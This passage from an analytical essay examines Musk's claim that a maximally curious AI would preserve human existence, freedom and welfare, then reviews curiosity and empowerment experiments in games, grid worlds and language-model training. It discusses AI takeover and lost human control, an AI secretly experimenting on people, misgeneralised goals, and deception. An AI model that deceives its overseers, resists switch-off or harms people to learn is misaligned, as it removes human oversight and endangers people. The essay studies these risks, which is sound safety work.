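4. Records, simulations and other creatures can't replace living humans as a source of knowledge. The AI therefore keeps humans in existence.
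5. It learns most about humans when they run their own lives. It therefore leaves them free.
6. It learns most when their lives go well, and it comes to care about their welfare for their sake.

The existence claim needs the first four premises. The freedom claim also needs the fifth, and the welfare claim needs the sixth.

### Comparing humans with the alternatives

Musk argues that an AI would keep humans because they are more interesting than a planet full of rocks, such as Mars. Patel objects that an AI could turn the same matter into something more interesting than humans. Zvi Mowshowitz argues more generally, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that an AI that maximises something has to compare humans with everything it could have instead, including whatever it could do with their energy. Such an AI might not keep humans even if they were far more interesting than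 rocks.

Musk replies that removing humans would give the AI only enough material for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

This reply depends on whether the AI would learn more from humans than from using the Earth's sunlight for something else. As a rough illustration, the Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. Suppose an AI that had captured the rest learned 10²⁰ bits a year, and that its learning was proportional to its energy. By taking the Earth's share, it would learn about 45 billion more bits a year, or roughly 6 for each of the 8 billion people alive. It would keep humans if it learned more than that from them, which seems easy. But if it became ten thousand times better at learning from everything else, it would have to learn more than about 57,000 bits a year from each person.

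Learning probably isn't proportional to energy, which supports Musk's argument. The billionth telescope adds much less than the first, so an AI with enormous resources would learn little from a few more. It would learn more by studying many different things, which is what Musk means when he says that an AI needs "scope" as well as scale.

However, this reasoning applies to an AI that already controls most of the solar system. An AI confined to the Earth would need power stations and chip factories that people own, and people might try to switch it off. At first it would also need people to run the factories. The most dangerous period would come after it could manage without people but before it had resources beyond the Earth, because it would then have the most to gain by pushing them aside.

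Patel also asked why an AI wouldn't find robots more interesting than humans. Musk answered that the robots would be copies of one another. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million varieties of robot, and Mowshowitz likewise asks why an AI that wanted variety wouldn't make the robots different. Alexander imagines an AI that has studied humans for a thousand years and begins to find the idea of intelligent lizard people more appealing.

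One answer is that an AI would already know a lot about any creature it designed, whereas it didn't design humans. But it could also let new creatures evolve without deciding how they turned out. A better answer is that it could keep both, by putting the lizard people on another planet and leaving the humans here, provided the Earth's resources mattered as little to it as Musk expects.

Musk's reason for preferring humans doesn't come from curiosity. An excerpt in Time from Isaacson's biography of Musk describes his argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. Page asked why it would matter if machines replaced humans, since a machine's consciousness might be just as valuable. Musk replied that he was "pro-human". A person can simply prefer humans, but an AI whose only goal was to learn would have no such preference, so it would not object to machines replacing humans whenever the machines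 were more informative.

### How quickly interest runs out

Even if humans are the most interesting thing in the universe today, an AI may learn most of what it wants to know about them. Alexander expects it to study human flourishing for a while and then move on.

Statistics gives an idea of how fast this could happen. Suppose the AI wants to know one average, such as the average height of adults, and individual heights follow a bell curve of known width. If it knew nothing about the average at the start and has measured n people, the next person tells it

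½·log₂(1 + 1/n) bits

about the average. The second person is worth half a bit, and the person after the first hundred is worth about 0.007 bits. After 10,000 people, one more is worth about 0.00007 bits. Measuring everyone else on Earth would then add less than 10 bits in total.

A sample of 10,000 people would be enough to answer many of an AI's questions about humans quite precisely, but other questions need far more people. A sample that size can't show how a city of ten million works, or how a rumour crosses a continent. An AI that cared about such questions would have a reason to keep a large population.

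The main reply is that human societies keep changing, so the AI could never finish studying them. Suppose the average it is measuring shifts at random between one person and the next, typically by a tenth as much as individuals differ from each other. In the long run, each new person then gives the AI about 0.07 bits about the current average, a thousand times as much as in the previous example. The amount stays at that level because old measurements keep going out of date.

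But the AI gains those bits only if it values knowing the current average. If its goal is instead to learn the rules behind human behaviour, random shifts are noise, like flips of a fair coin. The reply therefore works only if human history keeps producing new patterns that the AI can discover. In support of this, Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that living things offer new regularities at level after level, though they have no theory of such cases yet.

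Relying on change could also give the AI a reason to cause upheaval. If the random shifts were ten times as large, each person would be worth about 0.7 bits instead of 0.07, so an AI that valued up-to-date knowledge of people could learn more from a society in upheaval than from a stable one.

### Records, simulations and the AI's origins

An AI may not need living people to learn about humanity. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy their bodies because they are in the way, and study simulations of them. Most of the simulations would be crude, because those need less computing power, like the citizens in the city-building game *SimCity*, who are little more than preferences about traffic. After learning the general principles of intelligent life, Alexander's AI would take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

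A simulation can only be as accurate as the knowledge used to build it. If the AI has misunderstood how people make friends, its simulated people will make friends in the wrong way, and it can only find the mistake by comparing them with real people. So it would have to keep some real people at least until it trusted its simulations.

Extinction is also irreversible. The AI can't know what it will want to know in a million years, and living humans might help it find out. This is probably the best reason for a curious AI to keep humans alive after it has lost interest in them. But storing human DNA and the means to grow new people would take fewer resources and keep much of this option open. That would not preserve living languages or customs, though the AI might decide that recordings of them were good enough.

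An extremely detailed simulation might contain conscious people, in which case humanity would in some sense still exist. Alexander doesn't know whether the simulated people would be conscious, and he thinks the AI wouldn't care.

Schmidhuber's claim about origins might seem to give humans a special place, because no lizard person could have played the same part in the AI's history. Musk made a similar comparison in December when, according to Purificacion, he said that humans are the gods to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

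But an AI's origins are in the past, and most of the evidence about them is in documents, computer code and the memories of people who were there. Someone born 500 years later would have played no part in creating it. The AI might still study later generations to understand the kind of society that built it, but only while it had something left to learn from them. Schmidhuber's version of the claim has the same limit, because the AIs' interest lasts only until they understand.

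He is also hopeful because he expects advanced AIs to be interested mainly in each other and to find most of their resources in space, so they would have little reason to compete with humans. In that case, the AIs' indifference would protect people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that curiosity protects them, because AIs that cared less about humans would do less to save them from other dangers.

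### Watching and experimenting

Suppose the AI does keep living humans. It might still interfere with their lives, because experiments can answer questions that watching can't.

Imagine a town where half the people sing in a choir. Of the singers, 80 per cent are healthy, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. The AI thinks two explanations are equally likely:

- Singing keeps people healthy.
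- A comfortable childhood keeps people healthy and also leads them to join the choir, while singing itself has no effect.

The AI can't find out what kind of childhood anyone had. If everyone with a comfortable childhood sings and nobody else does, the two explanations predict the same observations, so the AI could watch a million people and gain 0 bits of information about which is right.

Now suppose it forces a woman who has never sung to join the choir, and checks her health a year later. If singing keeps people healthy, there is an 80 per cent chance that she will be healthy. If childhood is the real cause, the chance is only 20 per cent, because she didn't have a comfortable one. The AI can therefore expect to gain

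1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

from this one trial. The 1 is its uncertainty about her future health before the trial, and 0.72 is what would remain even if it knew which explanation was right. If it forces ten people to sing and eight of them are healthy a year later, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that singing is the cause.

Having to sing is a minor nuisance, but an AI that used the same method to find out whether hunger causes riots would have to make people hungry. It would also have a reason to keep the experiment secret, because people may behave differently when they know they are in one.

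Defenders of Musk's view can reply that the AI could ask for volunteers, or sometimes learn causes just by watching. For example, if the choir had too few places and chose its members by lottery, childhood would no longer determine who sang, and the AI could compare winners with losers. People also try out new laws and ways of life on themselves, and the AI could learn from the results.

Interference also destroys information. An AI that had meddled in every society could no longer find out how people live when left alone, so it would have a reason to leave some societies undisturbed. But it would need only enough undisturbed people for a comparison, and it would decide who they were. It could also end their freedom whenever it expected to learn more from an experiment. Curiosity therefore supports freedom for some people at some times, which is much less than the freedom claim requires.

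### Flourishing and suffering

Alexander suggests that an AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing. It might also find both interesting, and so make half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. He compares humans to fruit flies, which fascinate many researchers and are usually harmed as a result.

This is possible because the formula for information gain contains only probabilities, so it makes no difference whether the outcome is good or bad for the person. If "healthy" and "ill" were swapped throughout the choir example, the AI would be testing whether singing made people ill, and the expected gain would still be 0.28 bits.

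An AI curious about humans might not be interested in the parts of human life that people care about. Alexander imagines one that finds fingerprints endlessly complex and human food boring, so it grows a trillion fingers in vats and leaves people with only nutrient sludge to eat.

Musk told Patel that it would be more interesting "to see humanity grow and prosper" than to eliminate it. A prosperous society may well give an AI more to study, because starving people spend most of their time looking for food and have little left for writing novels, founding religions or following football.

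But Musk compares prosperity only with extinction, and there are many possibilities in between. Mowshowitz asks whether people would have a good time if an AI arranged their lives to be as interesting as possible to it. An AI that keeps humans because it wants variety would not make them all prosperous. It would have a reason to keep some of them unhappy, so that it could learn from their misery.

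Even if the AI always learned the most from happy people, it would value their happiness only as a means of learning, and would have no reason to keep helping them once it had learned enough. Caring about people for their own sake means continuing to help them even then, and curiosity, however strong, does not imply that kind of care.

### Truth-seeking without kindness

Musk also expects safety to come from truth-seeking. He says an AI with false beliefs would fail to understand the universe, just as a rocket built on a mistake would blow up.

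Patel replied that the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany had excellent physicists, whose search for the truth about physics didn't stop them from serving cruel governments. Musk answered that a scientist may be trapped in a system without believing in it, citing the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. By Musk's account, von Braun was sentenced to death for saying he only wanted to go to the Moon, and was reprieved at the last minute. Patel pointed out that von Braun still then helped the Nazis, and said that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had been an enthusiastic Nazi.

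Musk's answer may excuse some of the scientists, but it doesn't support his argument. If a truth-seeker serves a cruel government because that is the only way to continue his research, his love of truth has not protected the government's victims. An AI that valued research above everything might make the same choice under much less pressure.

Patel also distinguished between knowing the truth and telling it. An AI could design an engine that works perfectly and still lie about how the engine works or what it is for. Musk replied that the AI would at least have to know what is physically real. That is correct, but knowing the facts usually makes a liar more dangerous.

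Musk worries about AI that lies, and he cites HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to argue that nobody should force an AI to lie. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep the purpose of the trip secret from them. As Musk tells it, HAL concludes that it should deliver them dead. Mowshowitz thinks the story is about an AI that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted. He thinks HAL would be just as dangerous with two instructions that involved no deception, if killing the crew were a convenient way to follow both.

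An AI that looked hard enough for the truth might discover moral truths and act on them, but according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, it would not have to. Musk's argument gives no reason to expect that it would.

### Whether training would produce the intended curiosity

So far, the AI has had the curiosity that Musk intends. Alexander doubts that anyone knows how to create it. Developers can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different motives could produce the same behaviour. He imagines an AI that finds lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It passes every test of curiosity, but it might really have one of these motives:

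- It wants to know where every atom in the solar system is. Once it is powerful enough, it destroys the solar system, because an empty one holds nothing it doesn't know.
- It is curious only about things that already exist. It forbids people to have children, who would only make the world more complicated.
- It is attracted to complexity, in a sense that makes random noise more complex than people. It replaces people with noise, which is a relative of the problem with scrambled data.

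Mowshowitz finds a similar problem in Musk's claim that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. Mowshowitz points out that the easiest answer to find is "nowhere", and that the AI could make that answer true.

In both this objection and the empty solar system example, the AI wants to have no unanswered questions. An AI that maximised information gain would want to keep answering new questions, so it would have no reason to empty the solar system. But "understand the universe" could describe either goal, and an AI trained on that phrase might end up with the wrong one.

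Alexander accepts that every goal is hard to instil, including obedience, but he thinks curiosity is an unusually bad goal to get slightly wrong, because something close to the good kind might lead an AI to cut people open. Curiosity is also harder to practise instilling. Developers can give today's systems orders at work and learn from the failures, but it is less clear how a maximally curious AI would help in an office. Some researchers also hope to ask a slightly superhuman AI to solve the alignment problem, but a maximally curious one might prefer to study insects.

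He would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it started cutting people open. If Musk made it maximally curious from the start, he would have no way to reverse that decision.

Musk hopes to catch such mistakes by looking inside the AI. He told Patel that xAI was working on "debuggers" that could trace an error or an attempt at deception back to the stage of training that caused it. If these worked well enough, they would resolve much of Alexander's objection to the first premise, but they would not help with the other five premises, because an AI with exactly the intended curiosity could still decide to experiment on people.

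### Probabilities and lost control

When Patel asked why Grok would care about human consciousness, Musk answered that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties". He thinks it is better to try than not.

But giving an AI a goal can also do harm, so it makes sense only if the alternatives are worse. Alexander's alternative is to work on AI that follows orders. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, proposes an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.

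Musk considers lasting human control unrealistic. He told Patel it would be foolish to expect people to control AI once there was a million times more machine than human intelligence. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum post summarising Musk's July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, reports that he doubted humans would still be in control in ten years. It also mentions his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent risk of catastrophe.

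If he is right, people would eventually lose the ability to say "stop", which Alexander counts as an advantage. They would then depend on whatever values the AI had. This is a good reason to give it good values while that is still possible, but it doesn't support choosing curiosity. An AI that people couldn't control would be safer if it cared about them directly than if it kept them only because they were interesting.

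In 2023 Musk could reply that making an AI care about people directly requires somebody to decide what is good for them. He can't easily say that now that he wants to give AI his own values about freedom. In Huxiu's December translation, he also describes his ideal future as the one in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent AIs act as friendly guardians and promote human happiness, which curiosity alone would not make an AI do.

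In the same interview, Musk also says that humans should remain as a last line of safety for digital intelligence, because nobody yet knows how robust it is. An AI might agree if it thought a fault could disable every machine at once. It would then want people to be capable of restarting it, which it wouldn't need if it only watched them. But this reason would weaken as the AI learned to make reliable backups of itself.

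### Which of the three claims survives

The existence claim holds only under several assumptions. The AI must have a lasting curiosity that people can keep satisfying, and must not be able to satisfy it equally well with noise, simulations or creatures it makes itself. It must also get past the stage at which humans compete with it for resources. If these assumptions hold, the AI has a reason to keep some humans alive, though perhaps only a few thousand.

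The freedom claim also assumes that the AI would learn more by leaving people alone than by experimenting on them. This may be true for some groups and some questions, but it is very unlikely to be true for everyone all the time.

Even if all the argument's assumptions about learning are true, it does not follow that an AI curious about humans would protect them. The AI would also need a separate concern for people, strong enough to prevail when hurting them would teach it something.

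## Experiments with curious agents in games and simulations

Researchers have trained many curious agents, mostly in video games and small grid worlds. We can learn a good deal from these experiments about how the agents handle danger to themselves, but much less about how they treat others.

### Playing without a score

In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The rest included *Super Mario Bros.*, two mazes and two simulated robots. The agents received no extrinsic reward and earned reward only when they failed to predict what would happen next. The researchers recorded the game scores but never used them in training.

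The curious agent scored higher than a random agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games when it predicted only the features of the screen that helped it guess its own actions, and in 70 per cent when a random network picked the features. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, although its reward contained no term for or against hurting them.

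Beating a random agent is not hard, and in a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random. Burda and colleagues think curiosity worked as well as it did because game designers encourage players by showing them new things as they succeed. In *Breakout*, for example, the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. Repeated hits leave a more complicated pattern of bricks, so an agent that seeks new patterns also scores points.

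The researchers also had curiosity-driven agents play both sides of the table-tennis game *Pong*. Neither agent was rewarded for winning, and the rallies grew longer until they crashed the program that ran the game.

So curiosity can lead an agent to do what people want when someone has designed its world that way. Nobody has designed the world outside games so that whatever is new to an agent is also good for people.

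### When curiosity gets in the way

Curiosity can also help an agent with its task. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found it, but agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This literal version of the noisy-TV problem drastically slowed learning, though in long enough runs the agent sometimes still learned to reach the goal reliably.

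The noisy TV problem can also arise in games where nobody has added a TV. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues made *Montezuma's Revenge* less predictable by having the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. One agent, which earned reward for failing to predict the next screen, ended up going back and forth between two rooms because it could never know whether one more step near the boundary would take it across. It averaged 400 points at the end of training, while an agent with no curiosity reward scored 2,497.

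Random network distillation avoided this trap. An agent using it averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. In one run, the agent visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. Even without a reward for points, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms.

### Avoiding death and courting it

The agents in the large-scale study tended to avoid dying, even though they received no penalty for it and no signal that a game was over. Burda and colleagues explain that dying sent an agent back to the beginning of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, running out of lives brought back the full wall of bricks, which was just as familiar.

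Once an agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that it may do this because dangerous moments are hard to reach, so it has seen fewer of them than of safe ones. They did not test this explanation.

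If they are right, the same kind of reward can produce both caution and risk-taking. Suppose an agent earns 1 point of curiosity reward per step in a new part of the game and 0.1 per step in the familiar part, and needs 100 steps to get back after dying. It then loses 90 points each time it dies. If jumping over the skull earns 5 extra points but carries a 2 per cent chance of death, the average loss from dying is 1.8 points, so the agent jumps. If the chance of death is 10 per cent, the average loss is 9 points, so the agent keeps away.

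The engineers had also deliberately made the agent bolder. In ordinary training, a game over cuts off all future reward. Burda and colleagues give the example of Alice, a player attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. If a game over cut off all her future reward, she might be too cautious to try, but she loses only the time it takes to play back to the same place. The engineers therefore let the curiosity reward continue across games, and agents trained on curiosity alone explored more rooms as a result.

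They still counted points only up to a game over, because otherwise an agent could have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this forever. But an agent that has already collected every point it knows how to get loses little by dying, like the delivery robot after its last parcel.

A real robot can't start again after it is destroyed, so curiosity would give it a stronger reason to protect itself than these agents had. Curiosity would not give it the same reason to protect a bystander, because a bystander's death doesn't send the robot back to places it already knows. And if rare dangers are interesting, a curious robot might be drawn to fires and accidents that endanger people, like the AI in Byrnes's example of the burning house.

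### Lava, ice and control

*From Curiosity to Competence* compares several intrinsic rewards in a grid world with two hazards: lava, which kills the agent, and ice, which makes it slip so that it can't control where it ends up. The agent starts in a corner and must leave through a gap between walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by a short cut across the ice or by a longer but more reliable route. The researchers ran each version of a simple agent five times, for 10,000 steps per run.

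The agent that maximised information gain discovered the most, but it often risked death. It kept returning to the ice to learn exactly how the ice behaved, and slipped into the lava. The agent that maximised empowerment never died, because it stayed where it started. When the researchers added the two rewards, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided places it couldn't control once it had recognised them. It made more discoveries per death than an agent with either reward alone.

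In theory, an agent that maximises information gain loses interest in randomness once it has learned the odds. This takes longer on ice, where the results vary, than on ordinary floor, where the result is always the same and a few visits are enough. Here, each visit to the ice was dangerous. The agent also started again after dying, so Orseau's proof that a knowledge-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps doesn't apply to this lava.

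The researchers repeated the comparison with Dreamer, a more advanced agent that learns a model of the world from images. Combining the two rewards helped again, but less clearly. They also trained Dreamer on intrinsic reward alone in four kinds of grid, which were either harmless or harmful and either predictable or random. Then they tested it on new layouts where it earned extrinsic reward. Information gain and novelty did best in the predictable grids, and empowerment did better in the random ones. The combinations generally did at least as well as any single reward.

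In harmless grids where the walls moved at random, the information-gain version of Dreamer became fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal. This was partly because the researchers, to save computing time, measured how much each image changed the agent's estimate of its current situation, instead of its beliefs about how the world works. Randomly moving walls keep changing that estimate even when the agent has nothing more to learn about them. So an engineer can choose a reward that is immune to noise in theory and still get an agent that watches a noisy TV.

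The researchers argue for combining curiosity with control because each helps the other. A child who learns to walk can reach new places to be curious about, and what it learns there makes further skills possible. In the grid with lava, seeking control also made the agent safer.

But empowerment measures only the agent's own control, and an agent can increase that by changing its surroundings. Salge and colleagues let agents that maximised their own empowerment rebuild a three-dimensional world of blocks. When there were hazards, an agent first made changes that kept it alive, then changes that gave it access to more of the world. Agents with different bodies produced recognisably different worlds. The researchers compare this with the ruins of Machu Picchu, where an explorer can tell from the stairs and doors that the builders were human. By the same logic, a machine that rebuilt a city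 to increase its own empowerment would make it suit machines.

### Curiosity about another agent

Musk's argument assumes that a curious AI would find people more interesting than other things. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, ran an experiment that bears on a very simple version of this assumption. Two simulated agents move around a circle, and each feels a buzz whenever it crosses one of three things:

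- the other agent, which feels the buzz too;
- the other agent's "shadow", a point that moves along with it at a fixed distance and feels nothing;
- a stationary object.

The buzz is the same in all three cases, so an agent can tell them apart only by how they behave. Pairs of people in this experiment spend most of their time interacting with each other.

Each simulated agent had a network that predicted whether the next step would bring a buzz. If the prediction was right, the agent earned a reward of 1 − p, where p was the network's confidence. If it was wrong, the agent earned pⁿ, which rises steeply as p approaches 1. An agent therefore earned the most when a confident prediction was wrong.

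With this curiosity reward alone, the agents strongly preferred each other for a short time early in training, but showed no preference overall. Fernando and colleagues explain that any predictor has weaknesses, so an agent can always find ways to surprise itself, even with a stationary object.

The agents did come to prefer each other under three other rewards. The first was for imitating the other agent and getting it to imitate them. The second was for influencing the other agent and being influenced by it, which the researchers measured by how much one agent's movements revealed about the other's. The third used the same formula as the second but added a delay between sensing and acting, so each agent had to anticipate the other. A stationary object can't imitate or respond, so the agents couldn't earn these rewards from it.

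This experiment is weak evidence about how an AI would regard people. The other agent could only move left, move right or stay still, and a person offers far more to learn. The researchers also tested only one kind of curiosity reward. But it counts against the idea that curiosity alone makes an agent prefer other minds to objects.

In a further test, the first agent earned extrinsic reward whenever the second was in one half of the circle, while the second earned no extrinsic reward. With the reward for mutual influence, the first agent learned to guide the second to that half. Without it, the second agent didn't cooperate. The reward for mutual influence had made the second agent useful to the first, whether or not going there was good for the second.

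### Giving someone else more options

Engineers can also reward an agent for increasing another person's ability to act. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the formula

r = r_original + c·E_human

where r_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's empowerment and c is a weight. The agent doesn't need to know what the person wants, because more options make most goals easier to reach.

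In one test, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the agent could move the blocks. With the empowerment reward, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials. When the agent instead tried to guess the goal and treated every square as a possibility, the person succeeded half the time, because the agent sometimes put a block on the goal itself. When the agent had just two candidates and one was correct, the person always reached the goal, taking 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 under the empowerment reward.

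Du and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. The volunteers succeeded 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that had a small empowerment bonus, which mostly kept the craft stable. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Hovering scores well on empowerment because a stable craft in the air can still go almost anywhere.

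*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) reports a similar failure in a helper rewarded according to how many different places another agent, the leader, could reach. In one grid, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, so that the leader could get to an apple. In another, the apple was in a dead end. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end can reach few places. A helper that looked further ahead kept out of the way. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to defend the leader from its pursuers.

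The hovering copilot and the helper at the dead end both protected someone's options by stopping them from using those options. Options are only a rough substitute for welfare, and an agent that maximises them can be overprotective.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code, and avoids some of this by limiting what the assistant does. The assistant learns to fill in only the text that a language model can easily predict, so the programmer doesn't have to type the routine parts and still makes the design decisions.

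### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in 400 random layouts of a small grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant only to help the user, then checked whether the bystander had less influence over what happened next than with an assistant that acted at random.

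| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: assistant maximised user's empowerment | Bystander lost influence: assistant guessed user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no reason either to harm the bystander or to avoid harming it. In some layouts it moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In others the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it wouldn't help the user. An assistant that had guessed the user's goal often froze the bystander to stop it getting in the way. The empowerment assistant froze it less often, probably because its calculations allowed for a bystander that moved at random.

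Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for empowering both the user and the bystander. They looked at 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new reward increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user did worse as a result.

With more people, somebody has to decide how to weigh their interests. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by how many possible goals the person could achieve and how reliably. As with empowerment, being sure of achieving any one of k goals counts as log₂ k bits. They combine these numbers with the formula

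P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

where I is one person's power, the sum is over everyone, and ξ sets how much inequality matters. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each give a P of 1. If one of them has 4 bits and the other has none, P falls to about −0.09, although the total is still 4 bits. So the agent gains little by making powerful people more powerful.

Heitzig and Potham argue that an agent with this objective would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave the experiments to a companion paper. The agent does not need to know what people want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives two reasons for this design: people's preferences change, and nobody can identify them with certainty. The agent still needs a good model of how people behave when they have a given goal.

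These agents helped because their reward included a term for someone else's options, and none of them was curious about the people it helped. When the reward left out a bystander, the bystander often lost influence.

### Comparing agents with and without curiosity

Few experiments appear to have compared agents with and without a curiosity reward on harm to others, side effects or resource-seeking. A limited search of papers from mid-2025 to late 2026 found none.

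The closest recent result shows harm only to the agent's own learning, because there was nobody else in the environment. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests an intrinsic reward found by automated search in a setting with a reset action that was absent during the search. The agent's learning collapsed, and it learned less than an agent trained on the task alone. An intrinsic reward that works well in one setting can therefore be worse than none after a small change.

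Small simulations also leave out most of what people fear from advanced agents. The agents in these games and grids couldn't deceive their programmers, buy computers or stop anyone from switching them off, because the simulations didn't include such actions. Their failure to do these things is no evidence that a more capable curious agent wouldn't.

They were also poor planners. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six doors but only four keys. To finish it, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving two easier doors locked and giving up the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues' agents rarely managed this. An agent that can't save a key for later also can't carry out a long plan to gather resources. Better planning could also remove some of the bad habits, since an agent that understood the skull completely might no longer be curious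 about it.

The grids used by Yang and colleagues would suit a more direct test. Researchers could train the same assistant on the same layouts with and without a curiosity bonus, and count how often each version disempowered the bystander. The versions would have to be equally good at helping the user. Otherwise, one might disempower the bystander more often because it was more skilled at moving boxes, not because it had a worse goal.

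## Curiosity in language models, in training and in use

A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). In the simplest case, its whole environment is a question and what it has written of the answer. It has no rooms to explore, so engineers who want to give it a curiosity reward first have to decide what counts as new.

Companies have a practical reason to try making language models curious. Once a model can predict text well, they usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which tends to make its answers less varied. The model finds one way of answering that earns reward and stops trying others.

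### Rewarding unusual answers

When a model trains on maths problems, its extrinsic reward often comes from a program that checks the final answer. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried adding a bonus based on how often the model had used each line of reasoning. They converted each solution into a list of numbers and grouped similar lists together. Most solutions fell into the same few groups, so the counts couldn't distinguish new lines of reasoning from old ones.

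They then used the probabilities that the model itself gives to the tokens it writes:

B = −(1/T)·Σ log π(oₜ)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π(oₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t before writing it. This is surprisal averaged over the answer. The model earns it from its own words, unlike an agent watching a coin, which earns it from how the coin lands.

A model that maximised B alone would write gibberish, because random tokens are very improbable. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the bonus:

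r = r_ext + ω·min(|r_ext|/κ, α·B)

Here κ sets the largest bonus as a fraction of the extrinsic reward, α scales B, and ω is a weight that can fall during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ at 4, α at 0.5 and ω at 1. A familiar answer with a B of 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.05, and an unusual one with a B of 0.5 gets 0.25, the most allowed. Right answers then earn 1.05 if familiar and 1.25 if unusual, while wrong answers earn −0.95 and −0.75. An unusual right answer therefore earns the most and a confident wrong one the least, and no wrong answer can earn a positive reward.

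Dai and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its average score on four sets of maths problems was 48.2 per cent after ordinary training and 50.6 per cent with the bonus. On a hard American competition paper from 2024, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent. Ordinary training gradually made the model as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and the bonus prevented this.

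The bonus helped only if it shrank during training. When ω stayed constant, the average score was 48.2 per cent, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept ω high early and then removed the bonus abruptly, so the most successful model finished training with no reward for novelty.

For the many tasks with no single right answer, engineers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its score becomes the extrinsic reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus modelled on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of Pathak and colleagues. A small network predicts how the internal summary of the text will change when the language model adds its next token, and the bonus is the prediction error. The language model gets no bonus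 for choosing the token to which it assigned the highest probability.

To measure variety, Sun and colleagues collected ten summaries of each text and calculated the share of word sequences that were distinct. For one small model, the share was 0.40 before training with human feedback and 0.21 afterwards. The curiosity bonus restored some of the lost variety with little or no loss of quality. With the bonus, the small model's share was 0.28, and its quality score was slightly higher too. A larger model gained much less, from 0.12 to 0.14.

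### Why varied answers are not an investigation

Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling any of this curiosity. They criticise the maths bonus by name because it depends only on the model's text and not on how the world responds. A model could write fifty different guesses about a new material without learning anything more about it.

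They would keep the word for systems that meet four conditions:

- The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
- The improvement lasts after the observations have dropped out of the model's context, the limited stretch of text it can work with at one time.

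A fifth condition, that the agent chooses what to investigate, applies only to open-ended work. Their example compares two agents, of which only the second is curious in their sense. The first invents many hypotheses about a material and tests them in no particular order. The second works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and uses the result to plan the next one.

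A few existing systems come close. AutoDiscovery prompts a language model for its confidence in a hypothesis, tests the hypothesis on real data and prompts the model again. It uses the change in confidence to guide its search for further hypotheses. It chooses which hypotheses to test, but only about datasets that people have supplied.

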